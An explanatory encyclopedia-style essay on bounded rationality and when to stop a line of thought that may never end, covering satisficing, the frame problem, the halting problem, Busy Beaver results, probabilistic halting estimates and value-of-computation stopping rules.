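# Bounded rationality and limits on lines of thought that may never end

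## What is a cap on thinking, and why would a reasoner need one?

A cap on thinking is any rule that ends or suspends a line of thought before it reaches a conclusion. A line of thought is a sequence of reasoning steps directed at one question, such as which flat to rent or whether a conjecture is true. Chess players accept a cap when they play against a clock, and programmers set one when they tell a computer to abandon a calculation after thirty seconds. The person who stops usually cannot tell whether the line of thought would have finished a moment later, gone on for centuries, or never ended.

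Caps are part of the wider subject of bounded rationality, in which reasoners are judged in light of their limited time, memory and computing power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced the term in 1957 as shorthand for his case against basing economics on perfectly rational agents. Caps interest philosophers partly because of the hope that they might dispose of arguments such as Pascal's mugging, in which an unlikely but enormous promise or threat outweighs every ordinary consideration.

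### Expected utility and the work of calculating it

Simon criticized the model of a perfectly rational agent, who maximizes expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a bet might offer an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. If money measures value, the bet's expected utility is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. Declining is worth 0, so the agent accepts. If the chance of losing rises to two-thirds, the expected utility falls to ⅔ × (−10) + ⅓ × 20 = 0, and the agent is indifferent between betting and declining.

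That calculation takes seconds because the bet has two outcomes with known probabilities. The theory doesn't account for the work that harder calculations take. It assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent already knows everything that follows from what she knows. Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, raised this problem in 1967, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. To comply fully with the theory, someone who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. If the prize is €20 and the computation takes €30 worth of work, a bettor who complies fully loses €10, whereas a blind guess would have cost nothing. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox, but could not prove it.

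The statistician I. J. Good had used a similar bet, on the millionth digit, as early as 1950, as Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, recounts. Good's response was to put the cost of thinking into the account. He later called the result "Type II rationality", a coinage that Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, credit to him. Icard gives the idea a compact form, V = U − C, where U measures how well a way of thinking performs at its task, C is what it costs to carry out, and V is its overall value. Judged by U alone, a reasoner should go on thinking for as long as thought brings any improvement, however small. Judged by V, she should often stop sooner, and there are occasions on which she should not deliberate at all. (The value of computation applies the same subtraction to a single further stretch of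 thought.)

### Good enough

Simon proposed that people satisfice rather than optimize. They set an aspiration level, a standard for what counts as good enough, and take the first option that meets it. *Resource Bounded Agents*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference with flat-hunting. An optimizer lists every available flat, scores each one for cost, size, quiet and distance from work, estimates the chance of getting it, and picks the one with the highest weighted average. Much of the information she needs, such as the probability that flat B will still be free if the landlord of flat A turns down an offer, does not exist in any usable form. A satisficer only has to compare each flat with her standard, and need not remember the scores of the flats she has rejected.

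Critics object that a satisficer who stops looking will never know whether the next flat was much better. They also argue that choosing the right standard may be as hard as the optimizing it was supposed to replace. Someone who buys the first car on the lot, for example, has satisficed with a standard that was too low.

A standard can also be too high, which matters more for caps because satisficing ends a search only when the search succeeds. If no flat in the city will ever meet the hunter's standard and new listings keep appearing, the rule gives her no reason to stop looking. She also needs either a date on which she gives up or a way of lowering her standard. Reinhard Selten's aspiration adaptation theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, lets aspiration levels rise or fall with what turns out to be feasible.

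Simon later distinguished two senses in which a decision can be rational. Substantive rationality is about how well the decision solves the task. Procedural rationality is about how well the reasoner reached it, and in particular how she traded the quality of the decision against the effort it took. In chess, for example, Simon pointed out that an exhaustive search would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. A player who examines a few promising lines and moves before her clock runs out may miss the best move, and so fall short substantively, even though she searched about as well as anyone could.

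Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational or a forgivable lapse from rationality. Icard notes that "bounded rationality" can mean either the study of how far people fall short of an ideal or a separate standard for agents with limits. Defenders of the ideal compare it to a physicist's model without friction. They first work out what an unlimited reasoner would do, then ask limited reasoners to come as close as they can. Their opponents reply that "ought" implies "can". If Beth cannot lift a ten-ton truck off an injured man, she has no duty to lift it, and they think the same should hold for calculations that nobody can perform. Against this, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites cases from Richard Feldman and Earl Conee, including a mother who is psychologically unable to weigh the evidence that her son committed a crime. The evidence still supports his guilt, and it seems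 natural to say that she ought to believe he is guilty.

Every cap is a concession to weakness if the standard for good reasoning is a reasoner without limits. But if the standard takes limits into account, a cap can be right or wrong, and it makes sense to look for the best one. Savage's bettor is a strong case for taking limits into account, since it is hard to see what is admirable in spending €30 to win €20.

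Setting a cap on thinking requires reasoning about how to reason, which computer scientists call meta-level reasoning. They call reasoning about what to do or believe object-level reasoning. Hüllermeier and colleagues illustrate the distinction with tools that build machine-learning models automatically. Such a tool works at the object level when it fits a model to the data, and at the meta-level when it chooses which learning algorithm to try next. That choice takes a lot of computing time because the tool usually has to run a candidate to find out how good it is, so most of these tools operate under a time limit. One of them, ML-Plan, also determines automatically when to stop exploring new candidates and re-examine the best ones found so far.

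### Thinking that has no natural end

Chess is vast but finite, and so are many other impossible tasks. Christopher Cherniak considered a person who wants to check that her beliefs are consistent. If she has 140 logically independent beliefs, the combinations of true and false to check come to 2 to the power of 140, a number with 43 digits, and a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to get through them. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which reports the example, calls these combinations pairs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs.)

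Such a task at least has a last step. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term calculative rationality for an agent that would provably arrive at the best action eventually, however long that takes. An agent that needs 20 billion years can still meet this standard, but one whose line of thought has no last step may not.

*Cognitive Wheels*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1984), gives the best-known illustration. An imaginary robot, R1, must rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, so when R1 pulls the wagon out, the bomb comes too. R1 had the information that the bomb was on the wagon but did not infer that moving the wagon would move the bomb. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting. It has just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls,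 and has started on a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. The next model, R2D1, has a method for labelling implications as relevant or irrelevant. The bomb explodes while R2D1 is still outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore.

R1D1 could not have finished even with a slower fuse, because any set of premises has infinitely many logical consequences. R2D1's failure is more instructive, because the filter its designers added to save time had to examine each implication in order to reject it. Better knowledge would not have helped either. Dennett imagines R1D1 with perfect probabilities for every effect of its actions, including a 0.997 probability that the bomb will stay on the wagon as it moves. The robot would still have to find that figure among all the others before the bomb went off.

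Dennett was writing about the frame problem, a name for both a narrow problem and a broad one. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced the name in 1969 for the narrow one, a technical problem for robots that reason by formal logic. Such a robot concludes only what its rules allow, so it needs rules for everything that an action leaves unchanged. Salay's *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI* calculates that 100 actions and 1,000 properties would require up to 100,000 rules, most of them as trivial as "painting the door does not move the fridge". The solution is to presume that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* calls the common sense law of inertia. Logicians found this presumption awkward to formalize but have a workable version. The broad problem is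 how a reasoner finds the relevant facts without going through the irrelevant ones. Salay considered it unsolved, while Icard, in 2023, saw progress on it in modern AI systems.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the broad problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Hayes retorted that Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". Sperber and Wilson (1996) quote both lines in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*. Fodor held that rational belief draws on all the relevant evidence available, but they answer that nobody forms beliefs like that. Someone who cooks osso bucco for her grandmother remembers that Granny likes Italian food, and does not review every remark Granny has ever made about veal.

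On Sperber and Wilson's account, a mind holds several lines of thought at once and gives its resources to the one that seems likely to produce the most effect for the least effort. Hamlet stops pursuing one line of thought because another becomes more worth pursuing. Sperber and Wilson acknowledge that such a mind will pursue many useless lines for too long and abandon some with great but hidden promise. They also concede that a person with only one open-ended thought would have no general answer to Fodor's question.

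### Four ways for a line of thought to run on

Lines of thought can fail to end for different reasons, and a cap that suits one may do badly with another.

The simplest case is a search for something that may not exist. Imagine a program that tests the odd numbers in turn for one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as the even number 6 equals 1 + 2 + 3. The program will stop if it reaches such a number and run for ever if there is none. However long it has run without finding one, that alone does not show whether it ever will. The flat-hunter with the impossible standard is in the same position. Stopping such a search early risks missing a discovery, but it does not reverse any conclusion already reached.

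When each new consideration reverses the last, a reasoner always has an answer, but it keeps changing. McCarthy's example, which Dennett quotes, begins with a puzzle about getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a small boat. A listener proposes walking to a bridge and, when told there is no bridge, proposes a helicopter. Shown the intended solution, he objects that the boat may leak and, once the puzzle-setter rules out leaks, that a sea monster may swallow it. In ordinary deductive logic, a new premise cannot cancel an old proof. Everyday conclusions can be overturned because they rest on an unspoken "other things being equal", and nobody can list all the other things. A cap on this kind of thinking therefore helps determine the answer as well as the time spent on it. A reasoner who stops after thinking of the bridge will advise walking, while one who stops after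 thinking of the leak will advise staying on the bank.

Calculating expected utility can become an endless line of thought when an act has infinitely many possible outcomes. Suppose the outcomes have probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. If each is worth 1, the running total approaches 1, and a reasoner who stops after ten terms knows she has missed less than a thousandth. If the outcomes are worth 2, 4, 8 and so on, every term adds exactly 1 and the total grows without limit. If the signs alternate, so that the values are −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on, the running total alternates between −1 and 0 forever. A cap is harmless in the first case, but in the other two it determines the result, so the reasoner needs some justification for stopping at one term rather than the next.

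Finally, the argument may come from someone who gains from being heard. A salesman, a lobbyist or Pascal's mugger decides what the listener will consider and in what order, and can produce another consideration whenever her interest fades. She has some reason to expect that thoughts of her own that come to mind easily are worth attention. Sperber and Wilson argue that speech raises that expectation further, because addressing someone implies that the message is worth the effort of understanding it. A speaker with something to gain can exploit this, so the listener has to ask whether he included the next step because it is sound or because it keeps her listening. A cap also has a use here that it lacks in the other cases, because a speaker who knows that she will stop listening has less to gain from prolonging the argument.

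### Turing's result

A reasoner could manage its thinking more easily if it could test each line of thought in advance and drop only those that will never finish. Alan Turing's 1936 work rules out a general test of this kind for computations. The modern form of the result, known as the halting problem, is that no program, however much time and memory it uses, can correctly determine for every program and input whether that program will eventually stop. Many particular programs are easy to judge. For example, one that only adds 1 to a number and repeats will obviously never stop. But if lines of thought can be as varied as programs, no rule at the meta-level can always separate those that will finish from those that won't.

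## Can a reasoner tell that a line of thought will never end?

No general test can distinguish a line of thought that will never end from one that is only slow. A reasoner who waits long enough will see a line of thought finish if it ever does, but waiting can't show that it never will, because an endless computation can look exactly like a slow one until the slow one stops. For a particular line of thought, a reasoner can still look for a proof that it never ends, or estimate how likely it is to finish from the time it has already taken.

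### Proving that a computation never stops

A game that the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962 gives an idea of how much work such proofs take. All the Turing machines (the very simple computers that Turing used in his proof) with a given number of internal states each start on a blank tape. In one version, the machine that runs longest before stopping wins. With four states, the winner takes 107 steps. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that with five states it takes 47,176,870. That number is the critical time for five-state machines, so anyone who sees one run for longer knows that it will never stop.

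To prove this result, the group had to show that every five-state machine that runs longer than the winner never halts. They had 181,385,789 machines to consider and no universal method for deciding which ones halt, so they wrote many programs that each settled a large family of cases. Thirteen machines remained unsettled and needed individual proofs. One of them runs chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it enters an infinite loop. If it had been running since the Big Bang at a billion steps a second, it would have completed fewer than 10^27 steps and would not yet have reached the loop.

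Every size of program has a critical time, because there are only finitely many programs of that size and one of those that stop must run longest. But no program can compute the critical time for every size. If one could, a reasoner could solve the halting problem by running any program for the critical time for its size and checking whether it had stopped. Critical times therefore grow faster than any function that a program can compute. For programs with six states, the longest known run that stops exceeds a tower of powers of two (2 to the 2 to the 2, and so on) whose height is a tower of 65,536 twos.

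Some of these machines encode open problems. One with 25 states stops only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. Proving what the critical time is for 25 states is therefore at least as hard as settling the conjecture. For 748 states, the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove what the critical time is, assuming they are consistent. A line of thought can therefore be endless without the reasoner being able to prove it.

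### What a reasoner learns by waiting

Waiting can still change the odds that a program will stop. Calude and Stay's *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* gives the example of a toy computer with eight possible programs, each three bits long. Two programs stop at step 1, one each stops at steps 8, 14, 15 and 16, and two never stop. If a program picked at random is still running at step 5, it is one of six, four of which will stop. Its chance of stopping is therefore 2/3, down from 3/4 before it started. If it keeps running, the chance drops to 3/5 after step 8, 1/2 after step 14, 1/3 after step 15 and zero after step 16.

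The same reasoning works without a full table. Let q be the chance, before any thinking, that a line of thought will finish at all. Let S(t) be the chance that a line which does finish lasts beyond time t. A line may still be running at t because it will finish later, which has probability qS(t), or because it will never finish, which has probability 1 − q. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that it will finish as the first of these divided by their sum:

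qS(t) / (qS(t) + 1 − q)

In the toy example q is 6/8 and S(5) is 4/6, so the formula gives ½ / (½ + ¼), which is 2/3 again.

Outside toy examples, the result depends heavily on S. Suppose a line of thought starts with an even chance of finishing (q = 0.5) and is still going after three hours. If the durations of finishing lines are exponentially distributed with a mean of one hour, S(3) is about 0.05 and the line has about a 5% chance of finishing. If instead S(t) = 1/(1 + t), then S(3) is 0.25 and the chance is 20%. The two assumptions are hard to tell apart at first, since under both, at least half of the lines that finish do so within an hour. But a reasoner who gives up when the chance falls to 1% would stop after about 4.6 hours under the first assumption and after 98 hours under the second.

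The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a line of thought finishes in the next moment, given that it has not finished yet. Under the exponential assumption, lines that will finish have a constant hazard rate of 1 per hour. The reasoner doesn't know whether hers is one of them, so she has to multiply that rate by the chance that it is. This gives 0.5 per hour at the start and about 0.047 after three hours. Under the other assumption, the rate for finishing lines has fallen to 0.25 per hour by then, and multiplying by 20% gives 0.05. After three hours, the chance that the line will ever finish is therefore about four times as high under the other assumption as under the exponential one, but the chance that it will finish in the next minute is nearly the same.

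A constant hazard rate, meaning that a program has the same chance of stopping at every step, is convenient for calculation but describes computing poorly. Calude and Dumitrescu (2018) considered this model in *A probabilistic anytime algorithm for the halting problem* and rejected it because it treats the steps as independent trials, whereas what a program does at one step usually depends on the steps before.

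### A time limit from an assumed distribution

In their theorem, Calude and Stay assume a computable probability distribution over all possible running times, meaning one whose values a program can calculate to any desired accuracy. For any whole number k, one can then compute a time limit T such that the probability that a program still running at T will eventually halt is below 2^−k. For k = 10, that is less than one in a thousand.

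The method depends mainly on its assumption about running times. The probabilities of all running times add up to 1, so a program can add them in order, starting with the shortest time, until the remaining probability is less than 2^−k. T is the time it has reached at that point. This doesn't contradict Turing's result, because the method can make mistakes and relies on knowledge about running times that his result doesn't provide.

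The proof limits S(T), the total probability of running times later than T. The chance that a program still running at T will stop also depends on q. Calude and Dumitrescu built an algorithm on the same idea. It runs a program up to a cut-off and, if the program is still running, classifies it as never halting. They define the error rate as the chance that a program that does halt runs past the cut-off. Suppose the error rate is 1% and 9,900 out of 10,000 programs halt. At the cut-off, 99 programs that will halt and 100 that never will are still running. The algorithm classifies all 199 as never halting and is wrong about nearly half of them.

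The distribution itself is harder to defend. In Calude and Stay's example, each halving of the accepted error adds one step to the time limit, whatever the program's length. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) show in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* that real programs behave very differently. They ask how long someone running every program up to a certain length must wait until the programs that will halt but haven't yet make up at most a fraction 2^−k of the total. In languages that can express any program about as briefly as any other language can, this wait grows with k faster than any computable function. So no single computable distribution can be right for programs of every length, because the time limits calculated from it would eventually be too short.

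Calude and Stay argue in their defence that every computable distribution makes very long times rare, so the choice of distribution hardly matters in the limit. But a reasoner has to stop at a particular time, and the choice can then matter a great deal, as the gap between 4.6 and 98 hours shows. Calude later partly conceded this in *A statistical anytime algorithm for the Halting Problem*, where he and Dumitrescu call the choice "rather subjective and hard to substantiate".

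The type of computer also matters. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2006) gives a method for determining whether a program will halt on one kind of Turing machine. The proportion of programs it works for approaches 100% as the programs get larger. Bienvenu and colleagues explain that it works because the machine's tape has an end, and most programs soon run off it. That argument fails for a tape that is endless in both directions, and in 2015 the question was still open for such machines.

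### Can the length of a program set the limit?

D'Abramo (2005), in *Asymptotic behaviour of Turing Machines*, tried to limit the chance that a program halts at a given time, using only the program's length. A program of n bits can be given a counter that prints the number of steps, t, when it halts. The enlarged program is then a short description of t. There are only about 2^(n+1) descriptions of that length, so once t is much larger than this, most numbers of its size have no such description and cannot be the program's halting time. D'Abramo concludes that the chance of halting at time t is at most about 2^(n+1)/t, a bound that falls in proportion to 1/t. Calude and Stay use a similar argument to show that the times at which a program of a given length can stop become vanishingly rare later on.

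The counting is sound, but it does not give the probability that a reasoner needs. D'Abramo treats t as if it were drawn at random from all numbers of its size. But a program needs only one time at which to stop, so the rarity of eligible times doesn't show that it will never stop at one. Powers of ten are rare among large numbers, yet a program written to count to 10^100 and stop is certain to stop. D'Abramo also treats the limit for halting at exactly t as equivalent to the same limit for halting at t or later. The second limit does not follow from the first, because the sum of 1/t over all later times is infinite.

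D'Abramo (2006), in *Asymptotic behavior and halting probability of Turing Machines*, replaces the argument with a Bayesian one and puts the limit at about 2^(n+51) steps. He also gives a counterexample, a very short program that calculates an enormous number, counts up to it and halts long after the limit. He answers that nobody needs a probability if the code already shows when the program will halt. That is reasonable, but the estimate then depends both on the program's length and on how well the reasoner understands the program.

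Even if the estimate were right, it would seldom be useful. By the 2005 formula, halting starts to become unlikely for a 50-bit program after about 2 × 10^15 steps, or 26 days at a billion steps a second. (D'Abramo mistakenly gives about a year.) For a 100-bit program, the wait is about 80 trillion years. Calude and Stay cite a 3,484-bit program for testing Goldbach's conjecture, and they call it hopeless to run such programs up to their cut-offs. Calude and Desfontaines (2015), in *Anytime Algorithms for Non-Ending Computations*, proved that the cut-off from this kind of argument cannot be significantly improved.

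The length of a program also depends on the language. Calude and Stay point out that one can design a computer on which a single bit starts the search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, another famous conjecture, which makes the calculated limit very small. They ask for an "honest" choice of computer. An honest choice is even harder to define for a human line of thought, which has no agreed length in bits.

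### Learning from lines that have finished

Calude and Dumitrescu take a more practical approach and estimate S from observed running times, so they don't have to assume a distribution. They sample programs that halt, sort the running times, and use one of the longer times as the cut-off. Suppose someone wants to be 95% confident that no more than 5% of halting programs will run longer than the cut-off, and allows a margin of one percentage point for sampling error. By Calude and Dumitrescu's formulas, she needs 14,979 halting programs, and the cut-off is the 14,380th shortest running time.

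A sample of running times for halting programs can only include programs that somebody has seen halt. If the person collecting it gives up on slow programs, the sample will have too few long running times, and a cut-off based on it will come too early. Someone who judges how long thinking ought to take from the problems she has solved is in the same position, because she has no finishing times for the ones she abandoned.

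Zenil (2012), in *Computer Runtimes and the Length of Proofs*, avoids this problem by using very small machines, whose critical times are known. Of the 7,529,536 Turing machines with three states, 2,146,912 eventually stop, so q is about 29%. Half of those stop at the first step. Under the posterior formula with Zenil's counts, a machine still running after one step has about a 17% chance of ever stopping, and one still running after five steps has a chance below 1%. At least among these machines, most either stop quickly or never stop.

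Zenil then looked for the same pattern in mathematical proof. He gave an automatic theorem prover 161 short formulas to prove or disprove in each of 607 small sets of axioms, which makes 97,727 problems. The prover settled 91.2% of them in one step and 99.2% within nine, and the longest took 17. Zenil suggests using such figures to set waiting times. To settle 90% of problems, for example, one would allow the number of steps that settled 90% of the sample, which here is one.

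Quick early results can give a false impression of what is left, however. The prover settled 2,311 problems at the second step, only 473 at the third, and another 5,798 after that, including 1,344 at step nine. After the third step, a reasoner might have concluded that the rest were hopeless. The share of open problems settled at each step rose from under 8% at step three to 64% at step nine. Waiting alone can never raise the chance that a line will eventually finish, because S(t) never increases, but it can raise the hazard rate.

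The sample is also a limited guide to lines of thought that may never end, because the prover settled every problem in it. So q was 1, and a problem still open after 16 steps was as certain to end as one that had just begun. Zenil used a different prover to test 1,000 random statements in a richer language, and it found proofs for only 12% of them. He warns against extrapolating from small systems.

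### Belief while the search continues

In mathematics, an unfinished search can be evidence about the answer. Horvitz and Klein (1995), in *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, studied a theorem prover that decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises by looking for a counterexample, a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. Finding one shows that the conclusion doesn't follow, while searching every possibility without finding one shows that it does. So the longer the search goes on without a counterexample, the more confident the reasoner should be that the conclusion follows.

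To find out how much more confident, Horvitz and Klein ran the prover on 750 random problems. The conclusion followed in 30% of them. In the rest, the prover usually found a counterexample early, and only 20% of those searches were still going after covering 40% of the possibilities. If a search is unfinished at that point, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the conclusion follows as 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 0.68. The earlier formula gives the complementary probability. If "finishing" means finding a counterexample, q is 0.7 and S is 0.2, so the chance that the search will still find one is 32%.

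A reasoner who looks first where a counterexample is most likely to be can draw a stronger conclusion from not having found one. Horvitz and Klein tried a version of the prover that rearranged each problem before searching, and it found counterexamples sooner. Only 8% of the searches that would find one were still running at the 40% mark, so if a search was still running then, the probability that the conclusion followed was 0.84 instead of 0.68.

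These figures depend on knowing that the search is 40% complete. The problems came from propositional logic, in which the number of cases is finite and the prover can calculate it in advance. In first-order logic, which can make statements about everything in an infinite collection, the set of cases may keep growing as the prover works, so Horvitz and Klein point out that the fraction already searched is hard to determine. They propose putting a probability distribution on the size of the search, which again raises the problem of choosing a distribution.

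*Logical Induction* (2016) describes a procedure that keeps revising its probabilities for mathematical statements as it computes, and applies it to programs that never halt. The procedure comes to assign a high probability to such a program running past any given computable time limit. But if its axioms cannot prove that the program runs forever, the probability it assigns to the program eventually halting never falls to zero.

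## When is one more step of thought worth its cost?

Whether a reasoner should continue a line of thought depends on how likely it is to finish, how much the answer is worth, and what else the reasoner could do with the time. A one-in-ten chance of finishing may justify hours of work if the answer would save a life, but not even a minute if it would complete a crossword.

Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald combined the benefit and cost of further thought in a single quantity, the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) restates their definition as the expected improvement in the decision from performing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the thinking involved. The reasoner should perform the computation with the highest value if that value is positive, and otherwise stop and take the option that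 looks best so far.

The hard part of this definition is "continuing in the best possible way". Thinking is useful only if it changes what the reasoner does, and that may take many steps. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, gives the example of a chess player who is running out of time. She may ignore a complicated move because she doubts that she has time to work through it. The first minute of analysis is worth little to her unless she also has time for the rest.

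### When only a finished answer counts

The calculation is easiest for a line of thought that is worth nothing until it finishes. The expected gain from thinking a little longer is the value of the solution multiplied by the chance of finishing in that time. The reasoner should therefore continue as long as the value of the solution multiplied by the hazard rate (the chance per hour of finishing, given that the line of thought hasn't finished yet) exceeds the hourly cost of thinking.

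Suppose a solution is worth 10, an hour of thought costs 1, and the line has an even chance of finishing at all. Continuing is worthwhile while the hazard rate is above 0.1 per hour. If the durations of finishing lines are exponentially distributed with a mean of one hour, the hazard rate after t hours equals the posterior chance that the line will finish, which is 1/(1 + e^t). This falls to 0.1 when e^t = 9, so the reasoner should stop after about 2.2 hours. If instead a finishing line has probability S(t) = 1/(1 + t) of lasting more than t hours, the hazard rate is 1/((1 + t)(2 + t)). This falls to 0.1 when (1 + t)(2 + t) = 10, so the reasoner should stop after about 1.7 hours.

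When she stops, the line still has a 10% chance of finishing eventually under the exponential assumption and a 27% chance under the other. She gives up earlier on the line that is more likely to finish because the finish would probably come too late to be worth the wait. If she held out until the chance fell to 1%, she would wait up to 98 hours under the second assumption. She would spend about 51 hours on average for an expected prize of just under 5, an average loss of about 46. Stopping at 1.7 hours gives her an average gain of 1.8.

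As the solution's worth increases, the stopping time grows much more slowly under the exponential assumption than under the other. If the solution is worth 100 instead of 10, the reasoner should stop after 4.6 hours under the exponential assumption and 8.5 hours under the other, which reverses their order. For a solution worth a million, the times are about 14 hours and six weeks. If the stakes have no upper limit, neither do the stopping times, which matters when a mugger can promise any amount.

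This rule works in both examples because the hazard rate keeps falling. Imagine instead a proof that is certain to take exactly three hours. The time is worth 3 and the proof is worth 10, but the hazard rate is zero until the end, so under the rule the reasoner would not start. The difficulty also arises in real cases. Zenil's theorem prover settled a growing share of its open problems between the third step and the ninth. Horvitz and Klein warn that an analysis of a single step can miss the value of a longer search, and give a formula for any number of steps.

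Their formula also allows for a search to be useful without finishing, which the simple rule does not. In one of their examples, an agent must fight or flee, and the right choice depends on whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Suppose fighting is better only if the probability that the conclusion follows is above 0.7, and the search so far has raised it to 0.68. If the agent acts now, it should flee. If it searches a little further and finds a counterexample, it should still flee. If it finds none, the probability may pass 0.7, and then it should fight. All the value of searching further therefore comes from the case in which the search is still unfinished.

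### How long can the best reasoner go on?

In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) describe the general problem as a meta-level decision process. The reasoner has several options but doesn't know their exact values. At each point she can stop or perform another computation, which costs c and gives her some evidence about those values. If she stops, she receives the expected value of the option that then looks best. A policy specifies what she does after every possible series of results, and the optimal policy has the highest expected payoff after subtracting the cost of thinking.

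Their first result limits the average length of deliberation by the value of perfect information, which is the expected gain from learning every relevant fact before choosing. Under the optimal policy, the expected number of steps is at most this value divided by c. The reasoner could always stop before taking any steps, so the optimal policy must improve her decision, on average, by at least c times the expected number of steps. No amount of thinking can improve the decision by more than perfect information would.

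The limit applies to the average number of steps, and the number on a particular occasion may have no maximum. Hay and colleagues show this with an example in which a reasoner must choose between a safe option worth 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. The gamble succeeds either one time in three or two times in three, and she considers both rates equally likely. Each step of thought simulates the gamble once. A simulated success doubles the odds in favour of the higher rate and a failure halves them, so the odds depend only on the difference between the number of successes and the number of failures. Whenever the two numbers are equal, she knows no more about the rate than when she began.

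At a cost of 0.005 a step, her best policy is to continue until successes or failures lead by two, then take the gamble if successes lead and the safe option if failures do. Learning the true rate would be worth 1/12, because half the time it would lead her to a gamble worth 2/3 instead of an option worth 0.5. The average number of steps therefore can't exceed 16.7, and it is actually 3.6. But each time successes and failures are level, there is a 4/9 chance that they will be level again two steps later. (Hay and colleagues give this chance as 1/3, which doesn't fit the rates in their example.) She then has the same reason to continue as she had at the start, so she could exceed any given number of steps.

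In about one case in 660, she will spend more on thinking than knowing the true rate would have been worth, though on average she spends no more than the decision is worth. When she has been unlucky, the money she has spent is gone whatever she does next, and another step is still worth its price. Hay and colleagues write in their introduction that an optimal policy can "compute forever", but their own theorem implies that this has probability zero. A policy that takes infinitely many steps on average would have an infinitely negative value, so it could not be optimal.

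A different starting belief puts a fixed maximum on the number of simulations. In what Hay and colleagues call the one-armed Bernoulli process, the reasoner again compares a gamble with an option of known value λ, but now she considers every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. The more simulations she has run, the less one more can shift her estimate of the rate. After n simulations, the next one can improve her decision by at most λ(1 − λ)/(n + 3) on average. Once this bound falls to c or below, where c is the cost of a simulation, no further simulation can be worth more than it costs, so she should stop. She should therefore run at most λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations. This limit is largest when λ is ½, where it equals 1/(4c) − 3. If each simulation costs 0.001, she should never run more than 247.

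A cap of 247 steps would not hurt this reasoner, because the optimal policy never reaches it. She starts with a whole range of possible rates, so a long run of mixed results is evidence that the rate is close to ½, which means she has little to lose by choosing either option. In the coin-like example, the reasoner starts with only two possible rates, so evidence can cancel out completely and leave her where she began. Any fixed cap will therefore sometimes stop her when another step would have been worth taking.

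All these results rest on the assumption that the value of every option lies between 0 and 1. Perfect information then can't be worth more than 1, and the average number of steps can't exceed 1/c, or 1,000 if each step costs 0.001. Hay and colleagues could have used 0 and a billion instead, since the choice is only a matter of units, but they do need some limit. If an option might be worth any amount, the value of perfect information can be infinite, and the theorem then puts no limit on the average number of steps.

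### Why looking one step ahead stops too early

Finding the optimal policy can take a lot of work, because the value of the next step depends on all the steps that might follow. The usual shortcut is the myopic policy. A reasoner following it acts as if the next computation were the last, and continues only if the expected improvement from that computation exceeds its cost.

In the coin-like example with steps costing 0.005, the myopic policy runs one simulation and then stops, whatever the result. If that simulation succeeds, the gamble is worth 5/9, which is more than the safe option. A second success would keep the gamble ahead, and a failure would tie the two options, so she could take the gamble either way without losing anything. Since neither result would give her a reason to switch, the myopic policy assigns no value to the second simulation. But two failures in a row after the first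 success would make the safe option better, and the optimal policy continues to allow for that possibility.

Hay and colleagues prove that the myopic policy can stop too early but never continues when the optimal policy would stop. If the myopic policy would stop now and in every situation that further thinking could lead to, the optimal policy stops now too. They used this result to obtain the maximum of 247 steps, since after that many simulations no result could make another simulation look worthwhile.

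Callaway and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with an emergency manager who has to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. She can run simulations of the damage to each city, and wrongly leaving a city in place can do great harm. One reassuring simulation may not justify calling off an evacuation, though two or three might. Under the myopic policy, she could therefore skip even the first simulation and evacuate a city that was in no danger. Callaway and colleagues note that the policy is optimal when each computation brings a smaller improvement than the one before.

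To measure the loss, Callaway and colleagues used a simpler task, in which an agent predicts whether something like a share price will go up or down. The agent can buy up to 29 pieces of evidence before predicting, then gains 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. They had a program learn when to stop by mixing a generally low estimate, which counts only the benefit of the next computation, with a generally high one, which counts the benefit of perfect information. At every cost for which it was optimal to buy more than one piece of evidence, the learned rule scored between 6.78% and 35.8% higher than the myopic policy. It was never more than 5.19% below the optimum.

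The best mixture of the two estimates depended on the penalty for each computation. At a penalty of 0.001, perfect information was the more important estimate. At 0.1, the one-step estimate alone predicted the value of computation perfectly, because when only one more step is worth taking, a reasoner loses nothing by ignoring the steps after it. The myopic policy is therefore reasonable for hurried decisions but poor when the penalty for thinking is small.

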